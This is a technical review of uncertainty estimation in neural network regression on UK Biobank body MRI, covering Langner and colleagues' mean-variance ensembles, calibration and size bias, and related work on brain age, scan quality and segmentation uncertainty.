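When Langner and colleagues ran the experiments for their 2021 study, UK Biobank had released neck-to-knee scans of 40,264 people, but only about a quarter of them had a reference value for any of the study's six measurements. In *Large-scale biometry with interpretable neural network regression on UK Biobank body MRI*, Langner, Strand and colleagues (2020) had already trained a separate network to estimate each of 64 measurements from the scans, and the one for visceral fat had an average error of 0.14 litres. But these networks did not show which estimates might be badly wrong, and checking 30,000 of them by hand would defeat the purpose of automating the measurements. The 2021 study added predicted variances and ensembles to identify the doubtful estimates.

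### From a body scan to a flat image

The scanner covers the body in six overlapping blocks and records separate signals for water and fat. Langner and colleagues joined the blocks into one volume and averaged each signal from front to back and from side to side, which gave frontal and side views that look a little like X-rays. They placed the two views next to each other in one image of 256 × 256 pixels, with water in one colour channel and fat in another. The third channel shows the fat fraction (the fat signal divided by the sum of both signals) in one frontal and one side slice.

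A projection keeps the total signal along each line through the body but loses the depth it came from. In the frontal view, the fat under the skin of the abdomen and the fat around the organs behind it add up in the same pixels. The side view helps to separate them, but some information is still lost.

Five of the six reference values came from these same scans: visceral fat, abdominal fat under the skin (subcutaneous fat), total fat, total lean tissue and thigh muscle. An existing method had measured them by transferring outlines from labelled example scans to each new scan, with manual corrections. The sixth, the percentage of fat in the liver, came from a separate liver scan.

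Each network was a ResNet50, a standard design for image recognition, which started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and predicted all six measurements at once. Langner and colleagues standardised the targets and left missing reference values out of the loss. They trained each network for 6,000 steps of 32 images each, or roughly 25 passes through the data. They applied small random shifts to the images and, for the last 1,000 steps, lowered the learning rate.

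### The groups of scans

| Group | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans with reference values | 8,539 | Ten-fold cross-validation |
| Further clean scans with reference values | 1,107 | Final test |
| Scans with visible faults and reference values | 330 | Behaviour on abnormal images |
| Clean scans without reference values | 29,234 | New measurements |
| Clean scans from a second visit about two years later | 1,179 | New measurements |

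The test group had no reference values for total fat or total lean tissue, so the final test covers only four of the six measurements.

Visual inspection had found faults in 1,376 scans, and the 330 are those with a reference value. Langner and colleagues warn that all their evaluation cases had passed the reference methods' quality controls, which could have removed the worst scans. This effect seems to have been small, since about 24% of the faulty scans had a reference value, compared with 25% of the clean ones.

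### Four configurations

The experiment crossed two choices: squared error or the Gaussian NLL as the loss, and one network or ten.

| Configuration | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| One network, squared error | None |
| Ten networks, squared error | Variance of the ten predictions |
| One network, mean and variance | Predicted variance |
| Ten networks, mean and variance | Predicted variances combined with the variance of the means |

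Each of the ten networks was trained with a different tenth of the training data left out, as if the networks had been kept from an earlier cross-validation. The predictions of this cross-validation ensemble therefore differ partly because the networks were trained on different sets of people. Langner and colleagues thought that random starting weights alone might have made the networks different enough.

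Testing an ensemble by cross-validation means leaving data out twice. For each of the ten folds, the researchers set aside a tenth of the people and trained ten networks on different parts of the rest, which makes 100 networks per ensemble configuration. Each of these networks was trained on about 6,900 people, compared with about 7,700 for a network used alone, so the ensembles had a slight handicap.

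### What each change did to the error

The table gives the mean absolute error in cross-validation, in litres for the volumes and in percentage points for liver fat.

| Measurement | One network, squared error | One network, mean-variance | Ensemble, squared error | Ensemble, mean-variance | Reduction, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral fat | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.122 | 19% |
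| Subcutaneous fat | 0.222 | 0.209 | 0.202 | 0.191 | 14% |
| Total fat | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 15% |
| Total lean tissue | 0.650 | 0.632 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 11% |
| Thigh muscle | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.162 | 11% |
| Liver fat | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 6% |

The mean-variance ensemble lowered the error by an average of 12% compared with a single network trained on squared error. Ensembling alone lowered it by about 9% on average, and predicting the variance alone lowered it by about 5%. For visceral fat the two contributed about equally, while for thigh muscle nearly all of the gain came from ensembling. The table therefore doesn't support the discussion by Langner and colleagues, which loosely credits the whole 12% to ensembling.

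Langner and colleagues suggest that loss attenuation explains why training a network to predict the variance also improves its prediction of the mean, since the NLL gives less weight to people whose reference values are far off. Some of the other results fit this explanation, though the differences are tiny. For total lean tissue and liver fat, the single mean-variance network had a lower average error than the squared-error network but explained slightly less of the variance (96.2% against 96.3%, and 95.4% against 95.6%). Variance explained depends on squared errors, so the typical error seems to have shrunk while the largest errors did not.

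Fewer than ten networks would have been enough for the ensemble. Averaged over the six measurements, even an ensemble of two had better agreement and calibration than one network trained on all the data. *Deep regression for uncertainty-aware and interpretable analysis of large-scale body MRI* (Langner, Strand and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the group's methods, suggests that five may be enough.

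An error of 0.12 litres can be judged against how well other methods agree. The study compared its predictions with visceral fat values from dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose X-ray method, after a linear adjustment. On the same 4,491 people, DXA differed from the reference by 0.401 litres on average and the ensemble by 0.131. An independent machine-learning analysis of the same MRI scans differed by only 0.137 litres on 7,871 people, compared with 0.121 for the ensemble.

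The ensemble trained on values from the reference method and learned to reproduce them, including any systematic errors. DXA and the other MRI analysis had no such training, so closer agreement with the reference method does not make the ensemble more accurate than they are. The ensemble's uncertainties likewise estimate the distance to the reference method's value, not to the true amount of fat in the body.

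### Computing time

One network trained in about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and an ensemble of ten took 2.5 hours. At that rate, cross-validating one ensemble configuration takes about 25 hours. The finished ensemble processed about 60 people's scans per second, so all 30,000 new scans took less than ten minutes once the flat images were ready. Preparing those images took most of the processing time. The variance output did not noticeably affect speed.

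The method needs reference values from many subjects. In an experiment in the overview by Langner and colleagues, the relative error doubled when the network had fewer than 450 training subjects instead of 8,500, and tripled with fewer than 120. Networks that outline tissue in these scans have worked with 90 to 220 subjects, because each labelled scan contains many examples of where an edge belongs, whereas a regression network gets only one example per person.

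### What the uncertainty found

The uncertainty estimates worked most clearly for the person in the test group with the atrophied right leg. The networks badly overestimated this person's visceral and subcutaneous fat and moderately overestimated their thigh muscle. The uncertainty was high for all three measurements, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain scans would have found this person quickly.

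Among the scans without reference values, several of those with the highest uncertainty had problems that the original inspection had missed. Langner and colleagues found unusual positioning, minor image faults and signs of disease, and thought that some of these scans should have been excluded from the start. This supports inspecting the most uncertain scans. But the researchers don't report how many of those scans were normal or how many faulty ones had low uncertainty, so we can't tell how safe it is to leave the rest unchecked.

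The uncertainty did not reliably identify abnormal images, because many of the 330 scans known to be faulty had accurate measurements and ordinary uncertainties. For most measurements, however, the highest uncertainties belonged to faulty scans, so ranking a mixed collection by uncertainty would generally put those scans first for checking.

High uncertainty can also reflect a real feature of the body. Many of the people with the most uncertain thigh muscle values had severe fat deposits within the muscle. These deposits make the volume hard to measure, but researchers studying muscle and ageing would want to keep these people in their sample.

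### Errors in the reference values

Several of the predictions with the largest errors had low uncertainty. In some of these cases the image and the reference value did not match, and the reference value was probably wrong.

The strangest pattern was in total lean tissue, where the ensemble's predictions for one subset of people were consistently about 2 litres above the reference values. These people came from different imaging centres and different parts of the cross-validation, and Langner and colleagues could not find what the people had in common. Their DXA measurements were also higher than the reference values, which suggests that the predictions were closer to the truth than the reference values were.

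There is similar evidence for liver fat. In *Large-scale inference of liver fat with neural networks*, Langner, Strand and colleagues (2020) trained networks without an uncertainty output on an older set of UK Biobank liver fat values, and some predictions differed from these values by as much as 23 percentage points. They outlined the liver by hand in the ten cases with the largest differences. In such cases, 95% of differences from the manual result would be expected to fall between −5.4 and 7.3 points for the network, and between −23.5 and 8.4 points for the older UK Biobank values. UK Biobank later released a second set of liver fat values, which also disagreed with the older ones for these ten people.

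The scans themselves look normal, so the predicted variance stays low. Cases with a large error and a low uncertainty give a short list of reference values to check before training the next network. This only works for people who have a reference value. The published error rates also count some mistakes in the reference values as network errors.

### Larger bodies and higher uncertainty

The most serious weakness is that uncertainty rose steadily with the size of the measurement. Langner and colleagues found a linear relation between the predicted value and the logarithm of the uncertainty, so each additional litre multiplies the uncertainty by about the same factor. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the standard deviation were 0.10 litres for a person with 2 litres of visceral fat and grew by 20% per litre, it would be 0.17 litres at 5 litres of fat and 0.43 litres at 10.

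Larger people did have larger errors, so predicted uncertainty should increase somewhat with body size, but it increased more than the errors justified. On clean scans, removing people in order of predicted volume, largest first, lowered the average error almost as much as removing them in order of uncertainty, highest first. A good sparsification curve on clean scans is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises difficult images, since it may have learned little more than that errors increase with body size.

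The scans with faults are better evidence. Uncertainty was less closely related to size in these scans, and those on which the networks failed had much higher uncertainties than size alone would explain. The uncertainty for the person with the atrophied leg also stood out.

The pattern has several plausible causes. Some people in the training set weighed more than 150 kg, and bodies of that size are rare and vary a lot in shape. Many of the largest people did not fit in the scanner's field of view, and a flat projection probably summarizes a deep body less well than a thin one. The pattern also appeared in the disagreement between networks trained with squared error, so the variance output is not the only source. Langner and colleagues point to a similar effect in a study of fetal brain scans, where predicted variance rose with the age of the fetus.

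If researchers discarded the most uncertain 5% of measurements as a routine cleaning step, they would mostly remove heavy people, who are often the focus of studies of metabolic disease. *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a study of UK Biobank participants in which visceral fat more than one standard deviation above the average was associated with a 2.26-fold risk of future diabetes. Removing uncertain measurements would shrink this group and leave mostly its less extreme members.

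Langner and colleagues left a correction for future work. One simple option would be to fit a line relating log uncertainty to predicted volume on held-out scans, and to flag scans that lie far above it. This would flag an average person with an unusually uncertain result, but not a heavy person with a clear scan. The flags would need testing against actual errors, and the error bar should keep using the original variance until someone has also corrected its size. Any uncertainty ranking should also have to beat sorting by predicted value, a baseline that needs little computation.

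### Calibration for each measurement

Langner and colleagues fitted one scaling factor per measurement on the cross-validation results and applied these factors to the test group. The table shows the AUCE, the average gap between stated and observed coverage, before and after scaling.

| Measurement | Scaling factor | Cross-validation AUCE | Test AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral fat | 1.212 | 0.025 → 0.004 | 0.017 → 0.041 |
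| Subcutaneous fat | 1.306 | 0.035 → 0.005 | 0.028 → 0.010 |
| Total fat | 1.250 | 0.029 → 0.003 | – |
| Total lean tissue | 1.109 | 0.017 → 0.011 | – |
| Thigh muscle | 0.941 | 0.012 → 0.003 | 0.030 → 0.022 |
| Liver fat | 1.828 | 0.083 → 0.003 | 0.042 → 0.038 |

All six factors except the one for thigh muscle are above 1, so the original intervals were mostly too narrow, as one would expect after some overfitting.

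These factors seem to multiply the variance rather than the standard deviation, since the study uses "uncertainty" for the variance and the observed calibration error fits that reading. With Gaussian errors, the liver fat factor of 1.828 would imply an uncorrected AUCE of about 0.09 if it applied to the variance and about 0.18 if it applied to the standard deviation. The observed value was 0.083. The correction therefore widens the intervals for liver fat by about 35% (the square root of 1.828 is 1.35), not 83%, and those for visceral fat by about 10%.

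Only the test group is a real check of the factors. There, subcutaneous fat improved a lot, thigh muscle and liver fat improved slightly, and visceral fat got worse. The average over the four measurements fell from 0.029 to 0.028. Langner and colleagues call the improvement on the test data considerable, but that is true only of subcutaneous fat.

In a sample of 1,100 people, even perfectly calibrated intervals would have an AUCE of about 0.009 on average, because of chance. The AUCE of 0.010 for subcutaneous fat is therefore about as low as we could expect, but the 0.041 for visceral fat is too large for chance alone to explain.

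If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the visceral fat intervals were already about 5% too wide in the test group, and scaling made them about 14% too wide. The liver fat intervals probably went from too narrow to too wide by a similar amount, which would explain why their AUCE hardly changed. The scaling factors may have been too large because the final networks were trained on more people than the cross-validation networks, and so made slightly smaller errors than those used to set the factors.

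Intervals that are 14% too wide make little difference to someone reading a single result, since the "95%" range for visceral fat would contain about 97% of the reference values. The size bias matters more, and these AUCE values may not reflect it. If overall coverage is nearly perfect but the intervals for large people are too wide, the intervals for some other people must be too narrow.

An earlier version of the manuscript reported slightly worse calibration because of a mistake in converting the standardised outputs back to litres and percentages. Such a mistake doesn't change the ranking for each measurement and can easily be mistaken for overconfidence in the network, so the unit conversion is worth checking before fitting any factor.

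### Why liver fat is harder

The large relative error for liver fat (25.7% in cross-validation and 21.6% in the test group) comes partly from dividing by small numbers. The median liver fat in the older set of values was only 2.1%. The average error in the test group was 0.65 percentage points, which is nearly a third of the true value for a liver with 2.1% fat but only a fifteenth for one with 10%. The study's correlation-like measure of agreement was still 0.98.

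The type of scan explains much of the rest. The neck-to-knee scan records the signal at only two moments after each radio pulse. The liver scan records it at more, so its fat fractions are more accurate. A network can learn to correct a consistent distortion in the neck-to-knee scans, though it cannot restore detail that they never recorded. In their liver fat study, Langner and colleagues also measured liver fat in these scans by locating the liver and reading off the fat fraction directly. Even after a linear correction, the relation between these readings and the reference values was distorted between about 1% and 4% fat. The network learned to correct this distortion, and its average error was 0.77 points, compared with 1.03 for the direct readings.

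The way the image is flattened also affects the error. An earlier network that received only the projections had 95% of its errors between about −4.0 and 4.2 points. With slices that showed the fat fraction directly, the range shrank to between −2.2 and 2.3 points on the same collection, so almost half of the original error came from the way the researchers compressed the scan. The 2021 networks received such slices as their third colour channel, but Langner and colleagues think an image devoted to the upper body might still do better.

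The reference values also limit how accurate a network can be. UK Biobank's two sets of liver values both come from the dedicated liver scan, yet they differ by about 15% on average. A network trained on that scan should have an error below 22%, but it is unlikely to reach the 2% or 3% error of the other measurements.

The networks correctly ranked liver fat as the least reliable measurement, giving it the highest uncertainty relative to its size, but its intervals were also the most overconfident before scaling. The interval matters when checking whether someone is above 5.5%, the usual threshold for fatty liver disease. In the older study, the network identified 89% of the people above that threshold. If the prediction is 5% and the typical error is more than half a percentage point, it remains unclear whether the person is above the threshold.

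### MIMIR and its 72 measurements

The group next turned the method into a program for general use, first described in 2021. In *MIMIR*, Langner, Martínez Mora and colleagues extended the method to 72 measurements, including organ volumes, height, weight, age, grip strength, pulse rate and type 2 diabetes status, and cross-validated it on data from 38,916 participants.

MIMIR replaces the ensemble with four mean-variance networks, each predicting its own group of measurements, and corrects the predicted variances with scaling factors. The 2021 study had already called a single mean-variance network a practical choice when computing time or storage is limited. On the original six measurements, the single network's average error was about 9% higher than the ensemble's. Using a single network also means that disagreement between networks no longer contributes to the intervals. They depend only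 on the predicted variance, and one scaling factor has to correct for any uncertainty it misses.

The test covered more measurements than the earlier one. On data that UK Biobank released later, the median error for twelve body composition measurements was 3%, and the individual prediction intervals were mostly well calibrated. This is good evidence that the simpler design works for new participants in the same study. They were scanned on the same type of scanner and had similar backgrounds to the earlier participants, so the results don't show how well it would work at other hospitals.

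Predictions are more useful for some of the 72 measurements than for others. In the earlier study of 64 measurements by Langner and colleagues, pulse rate and grip strength were the hardest to predict, as expected, since a scan of the trunk contains little information about either. A well-calibrated interval for visceral fat can be narrow, but one for pulse rate would be nearly as wide as the range in the whole population, and therefore almost useless.

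Langner, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2022) summarize the program for potential users in *MIMIR (Medical Inference on MRI with Image-based Regression)*. They restrict the program to research and exclude diagnosis. They also warn that flattening the scan limits accuracy for small structures such as the kidneys.

### What followed

Some later work from Uppsala kept the variance output. Ahmad, Öfverstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Uncertainty-Aware Deep Regression with Cohort Saliency Analysis*, applied a mean-variance ResNet50 to CT images of 2,724 people from two other health studies. Each input combined three slices, through the liver, abdomen and thigh, and the network estimated the areas of liver, visceral fat and thigh muscle. They describe the work as a feasibility study.

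The most recent paper went the other way. Marttala, Langner and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Deep Regression*, addressed MIMIR's weakness with small organs. They marked a region, such as the kidneys, in one male and one female scan and used image registration, which aligns one body with another, to find the same region in everyone else. The network then received a collage of slices and projections from that region at higher resolution. The relative error for kidney volume fell to 2.8%, compared with 7% for MIMIR. (The abstract gives a best $R^2$ of 0.984, but this is the correlation coefficient for kidney volume, and the actual $R^2$ is 0.967.)

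Marttala and colleagues report no uncertainty for individual subjects. They use no predicted variance or ensemble and give no prediction intervals. They do give 95% limits of agreement, which for kidney volume run from about −19 to +19 millilitres. This range is the same for every subject, so it is in effect a homoscedastic error bar. They also average maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions. These maps show that the networks generally relied on the kidneys, but they can't show whether the value for a particular person is wrong.

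A predicted variance would have been especially interesting for their second target, the volume of the heart's left ventricle when full. The relative error was 9.8%, and there were good reasons for it to vary between people. The neck-to-knee scan is not synchronised with the heartbeat, so it can capture the heart at any point in the beat. The reference values were also unreliable, with some as high as 15,000 millilitres. Marttala and colleagues removed every value above 260 millilitres, but this leaves any plausible-looking errors in the data.

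Their training code was released publicly with the earlier uncertainty work, so adding a variance output should take little effort. Until someone does, the best kidney measurements from this line of work lack an error estimate for each person, although the less accurate ones from MIMIR include it.

Genetic studies have another way to deal with imperfect predictions. In *Scaling genetic discovery for organ volumes using machine learning-assisted imputation*, Naz, Whitcher and colleagues used blood tests, body measurements and similar data to estimate fat, muscle and organ volumes for 370,568 UK Biobank participants who had never had an MRI scan. They then used participants with scans to correct the resulting bias in the genetic associations. This approach needs no variance for each person, because the result is an average over hundreds of thousands of people. It would not help a researcher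 decide whether to trust one participant's visceral fat value.

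## Quality estimates in other large imaging collections

Researchers working with other large imaging collections have used uncertainty estimates not just for error bars on body measurements, but also to judge how far to trust an estimate of a person's apparent age, whether a scan or an outline is good enough to use, and how much weight to give each person in a statistical analysis.

### Error bars on estimated age

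Age is a convenient target for a network because every participant's exact age is known. Ecker, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality*, estimated the age of the brain, heart, kidneys, liver, pancreas, spleen and retina from UK Biobank scans. They used predicted variance, training a separate network for each organ with the Gaussian NLL to output a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. Each network was trained only on people with no recorded disease of that organ.

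On healthy test participants, the average error was 2.66 years for the brain and 3.21 years for the heart, but more than 6.5 years for the retina. The people with retinal scans had ages with a standard deviation of 8.3 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have done about as well. Yet the retinal predictions had a correlation of about 0.84 with true age, which would normally allow an average error near 3.6 years, so they probably contain a systematic shift. A predicted variance can increase to account for such a shift, but it does not indicate the shift's direction.

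Brain-age studies treat the difference between predicted and actual age as a measure of how the brain has aged, whereas most regression tasks would treat it as error. If the network predicts an age of 66 for a 60-year-old, it may be wrong by six years, or the person's brain may have aged faster than usual.

The predicted variance can't be used to determine which of these is true. A network trained on healthy people learns how widely their true ages scatter around its prediction for similar-looking organs. This scatter comes from image noise and the network's mistakes, but also from real differences in how fast healthy people age. A large $\sigma$ can therefore mean that the measurement is poor or that people with such organs vary in age.

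Scanning the same people twice within a few weeks would help show how much of the predicted variance comes from scan noise, because their organs barely age in that time. If the predicted standard deviation were 3.4 years and the differences between each person's two estimates had a standard deviation of 1.4 years, the noise of one scan would be $1.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.0$ year, since each difference contains the noise of two scans. Almost all of the predicted variance would then come from something stable, which could be biology or an error that the network repeats on every scan of that person.

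The brain age gap's association with later health is better evidence that part of it is biological. Ecker and colleagues found that each extra year of apparent brain age came with a 13% higher risk of death and a 49% higher risk of Alzheimer's disease. People later diagnosed with Alzheimer's had an average brain age gap 4.36 years higher than healthy participants. These are group averages, so a six-year gap in one person could still be mostly error.

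Ecker and colleagues made little use of the predicted standard deviations. They labelled a person's organ as ageing fast if its gap exceeded one standard deviation of all the gaps for that organ, so each organ's threshold was the same for everyone. If the gaps are Gaussian, about 16% of people exceed this threshold by definition. They also did not report whether the predicted standard deviations matched the errors.

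Age gaps are also affected by regression to the mean. When an image only partly determines age, the best prediction lies closer to the average age than the true age does. With an average age of 65 and a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and true age, 75-year-olds would get an average prediction of $65 + 0.8^2 \times 10 = 71.4$ years. On average, they would seem to be ageing slowly, and younger people would seem to be ageing fast. Ecker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the relation between gap and true age and subtracting it, while keeping differences related to sex and disease.

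### Brain age in the German National Cohort and before birth

Ecker and colleagues built on work by Hepp and colleagues, who also used predicted variance. Hepp and colleagues worked with brain scans from the German National Cohort, a health study of the general population. Demircioğlu, Nassenstein and Umutlu (2023), in *Pediatric age estimation from thoracic and abdominal CT scout views*, cite that work as having an average error of 3.2 ± 2.5 years and an average uncertainty of 2.9 ± 0.6 years.

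These figures allow a rough calibration check. If the numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations, the root mean squared error is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 4.1$ years. The predicted root mean squared error is only about 3.0 years, assuming that "uncertainty" means a standard deviation. The intervals would then be too narrow by a factor of nearly 1.4, and "95%" intervals would contain about 85% of true ages. The uncertainty also varied little between people, so it may have been little more informative than a single error bar for everyone.

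Hahn and colleagues studied more than 10,000 members of the same cohort with a network that predicts several quantiles of a person's age and repeats the prediction with Monte Carlo dropout.

Förster, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *MRI-derived estimation of biological aging in patients with affective disorders*, scanned 75 people twice, about nine years apart, and applied this network to the scans. About half of the people had depression or bipolar disorder. The researchers corrected each age gap for its uncertainty. The simplest such correction divides the gap by its standard deviation, so a gap of six years becomes 2 if the standard deviation is three years and 1 if it is six years. This makes a bad scan less likely to make someone look abnormal, but it also makes a real abnormality look smaller if the illness itself raises the uncertainty.

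Patients who returned to hospital between the scans had an average gap of 4.2 years, compared with 1.7 years for those who did not. But predictions of who would return were only 64% accurate in cross-validation, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.071). The study was too small to show whether correcting for uncertainty helped.

Even the healthy participants' average gap fell from 1.97 to 0.04 years between the two scans, though their brains had presumably not become younger relative to their age. Regression to the mean would produce this drop as people in their thirties approach the average age of the training set, but changes to the scanners could also contribute.

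Shi and colleagues (2020) estimated the age of fetal brains with an ensemble whose networks also predicted variances. The average error was 0.767 weeks, a little over five days, and Demircioğlu and colleagues note that the method also helped to identify several prenatal brain diseases. Langner and colleagues noted that uncertainty in this study rose with age. The rise may be partly justified, since differences in growth accumulate during pregnancy. Pregnancy dates are estimates, so some of the error may come from the reference ages.

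### Which fault spoiled the scan

In *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality*, Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2020) tried to identify why a scan is unreliable by splitting a predicted variance into one part for each kind of fault. A radiographer needs to know the cause because movement requires another scan, while noise may require an engineer.

They started with 272 brain scans without visible faults from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and used 80% of them for training. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, known as k-space. Shaw and colleagues altered these frequencies to simulate noise, blurring, stripes from radio interference, and wraparound, where part of the body appears on the wrong side of the image. The networks outlined the brain's grey matter, and the loss for each voxel was

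$$L = \frac{\text{CE}}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where CE is the ordinary classification loss and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance due to fault $i$. The loss depends only on the total, so a network trained on it alone could divide the total among the faults in any way. Shaw and colleagues therefore trained the networks in stages.

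1. A first network learns from clean scans. Its variance represents the difficulty of the task itself.
2. For each fault, a teacher network learns from a mixture of clean scans and scans with that fault. It has to reproduce the first network's task variance, and a second output accounts for the variance that the fault adds.
3. A student network learns from scans with all the faults and has to reproduce the variances of the first network and the teachers.

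Adding the variances assumes that the faults act independently. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that blur and noise can interact, and that some uncertainty leaks from one output into another. They support splitting the uncertainty by fault mostly with example images, so it is unclear how often the largest variance would identify the right fault.

The evidence for the total fault variance is stronger. Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2021) added simulated movement in a longer version of the work, *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation*, and compared the total with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 1. The rank correlation was −0.850, so scans with higher variance tended to have worse outlines. The correlation was only 0.326 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.200 for the contrast-to-noise ratio, two common measures of image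 quality. This comparison favoured the network, because the test scans contained the same kinds of simulated faults as its training scans.

Results on real scans were less clear. Scans that human raters had rejected had higher fault variance than clean ones, but the two groups overlapped more than Shaw and colleagues had expected. One reason is that raters sometimes reject a scan for a fault in the neck or outside the skull, which does not affect the grey matter. A low variance is then correct for measuring grey matter, even though the rater rejected the scan.

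Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating MRI Image Quality via Image Reconstruction Uncertainty*, tested this distinction between visual quality and quality for a task. They trained one network to restore the clean image, outline the grey matter, and predict a variance for each task. When they added noise to part of a scan, the variance for restoration rose, while the variance for the outline stayed about the same. In a separate experiment on restoration alone, the predicted uncertainty explained on average 85% of the variation in error as the noise increased. That network also gave high uncertainty to some scans that raters had called clean but that contained faults they had missed.

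This work depended on simulated faults. Shaw and colleagues also trained a network on 106 real pairs of scans, each with a good and a faulty scan of the same person. It mostly learned to predict uncertainty where the two scans did not line up.

### Segmentation uncertainty and human quality ratings

In *Knowing What You Know in Brain Segmentation Using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Rho and colleagues (2019) used sampling and a much larger training set of 9,184 brain scans from many sites. Their network divides the brain into 50 classes and uses a form of dropout that learns a dropout rate for each filter and an uncertainty for each weight. They averaged the class probabilities from ten passes, computed the entropy for each voxel, and used the mean over the brain as the quality score. They call this score aleatoric, but the entropy of averaged probabilities also includes disagreement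 between the passes.

They tested it on 418 scans from a site that had contributed no training data. Two people had rated each scan from 1 to 4, and McClure and colleagues counted ratings above 2 as bad. They compared it with MRIQC, a program that combines many automatic measures of image quality.

The uncertainty from the network with learned dropout distinguished good scans from bad ones better than MRIQC did (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶). However, an ordinary network without sampling also beat MRIQC (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴), as did a network with a fixed dropout rate (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵). Learned dropout was significantly better than both of these networks (p ≈ 0.001), but the p-values do not measure the size of any of these differences. Much of the benefit seems to come from judging a scan by how well a network can segment it, whichever method supplies the uncertainty.

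The learned dropout also improved the segmentation itself. At the new site, the average Dice score was 0.792 with learned dropout and 0.733 with the ordinary network. That improvement could justify running the ten passes even for someone who doesn't need a quality score.

### From uncertain voxels to an uncertain volume

Researchers often want the volume of a structure, so they have to combine the uncertainties of its voxels. In *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*, Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2023) estimated the uncertainty of brain tissue volumes with both predicted variance and Monte Carlo dropout, drawing 50 segmentations with each. The spread of volumes from the predicted variance was smaller by several orders of magnitude, so they used only dropout for their error bars.

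The noise sampling probably explains this. The predicted variance adds independent noise to every voxel, and independent errors largely cancel in a sum. Suppose 100,000 voxels at the edge of a structure each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm³. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the volume is $0.3\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 95$ mm³, or about 0.1 millilitres. If the whole edge shifts together, the standard deviation is 30 millilitres. Errors in real outlines tend to be correlated, because a network that places an edge too far out usually does so for many neighbouring voxels.

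The same problem affects the error bars on grey matter volume that Shaw and colleagues obtained by summing voxel variances. A network that predicts the volume directly, like those for body composition, avoids this problem because its predicted variance is trained against the error in the total volume.

### Finding bad outlines of the heart

Ng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Cardiac MRI Segmentation*, compared sampling, ensembles and predicted distributions on the same task. The task was to outline the cavities of both ventricles and the muscle of the left ventricle in heart scans of 4,845 healthy UK Biobank participants, 569 of whom were in the test set.

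The four methods were Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and a stochastic segmentation network. The stochastic segmentation network predicts a distribution of class scores that includes correlations between pixels, so an edge can move as a whole from one sample to the next.

Ng and colleagues measured the average distance between each sampled outline and the average outline. A larger distance indicates a less certain segmentation. They called a segmentation poor if its outline was further from the manual outline than two human observers' outlines typically are from each other. This standard is strict because many outlines by a second human would also fail it.

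All the methods found poor segmentations about equally well, with the deep ensemble slightly ahead. To leave poor outlines in only 5% of the images, a reviewer would have to check between 31% and 48% of them using the ensemble's uncertainty, or about 75% choosing at random. Checking 75% at random leaves a quarter of the poor outlines, which implies that about 20% of the images had poor outlines at the start.

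| Structure | Images to review | Poor outlines among those reviewed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle cavity | 48% | 31% |
| Left ventricle muscle | 38% | 39% |
| Right ventricle cavity | 31% | 48% |

With a perfect ranking, only about 15% of the outlines would have needed review. The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds. If 20% of the outlines were poor and 5% still are after review, the review missed a quarter of the poor ones.

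Ng and colleagues also compared review guided by uncertainty with a simpler rule of reviewing the top and bottom slices of the heart first, because outlines there are usually worse. For the muscle, the slice rule required checking 59% of images, compared with 38% using the uncertainty. They estimate that, for 10,000 people, using the uncertainty would save about 580 hours over the slice rule and 940 hours over random review. Under the same assumptions, review guided by uncertainty would still take nearly 1,000 hours.

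The uncertainty was unreliable for the worst images. As Ng and colleagues added noise or blur, it first rose and then fell, because the networks began labelling the whole image as background with high confidence. They suggest adding simple plausibility checks, such as flagging any left ventricle with a volume below 50 millilitres. These checks take almost no computation and catch failures that a threshold on uncertainty would miss.

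### Weighting people by the precision of their measurements

A study can also keep every scan and give the uncertain ones less weight. If measurement $y_i$ has variance $v_i$, the inverse-variance weighted average is

$$\hat m = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}.$$

Suppose two scans of one person give fat estimates of 4.0 litres, with a variance of 0.01, and 4.6 litres, with a variance of 0.04. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 100 and 25 and an average of 4.12 litres. If the errors are independent, the variance of this average is 1/125 = 0.008, which is lower than that of either scan and the lowest any weighted average can have.

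Chen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Subject‐Level Segmentation Precision Weights for Volumetric Studies Involving Label Fusion*, used sampling without a neural network to estimate the error of each hippocampal volume measured from ADNI scans. Their method segments a new scan by aligning it with 35 atlases, which are brain scans that experts have already labelled, and combining the labels. They drew 300 random sets of 35 atlases with replacement, measured the volume with each set, and used the variance of the 300 volumes as the error estimate.

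These variances correlated only weakly with 62 image-quality measures from MRIQC, with coefficients from −0.29 to 0.24. A clear image can still be hard to segment if the brain differs from those in the atlases. The atlases came from healthy volunteers with an average age of 34, and the variances were indeed higher for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy participants of similar age.

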